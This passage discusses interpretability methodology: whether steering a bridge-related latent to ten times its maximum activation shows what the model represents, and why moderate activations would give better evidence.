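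This defence works against the view that the latent merely correlates with the bridge in the input, but less well against the view that it represents San Francisco's landmarks, with the bridge as the main example, because later layers could use such a direction to retrieve the same facts. The defence is also weaker when the activation is ten times the maximum than when it is normal. Later layers learned to use the range of activity that occurs in ordinary text, and Anthropic suggests that adding a large constant may put the model in a state that is "ungrammatical" for it. A reply about the toll with the latent set to one or two times its maximum would be better evidence of how the model uses the direction than a claim to be a bridge at ten times.
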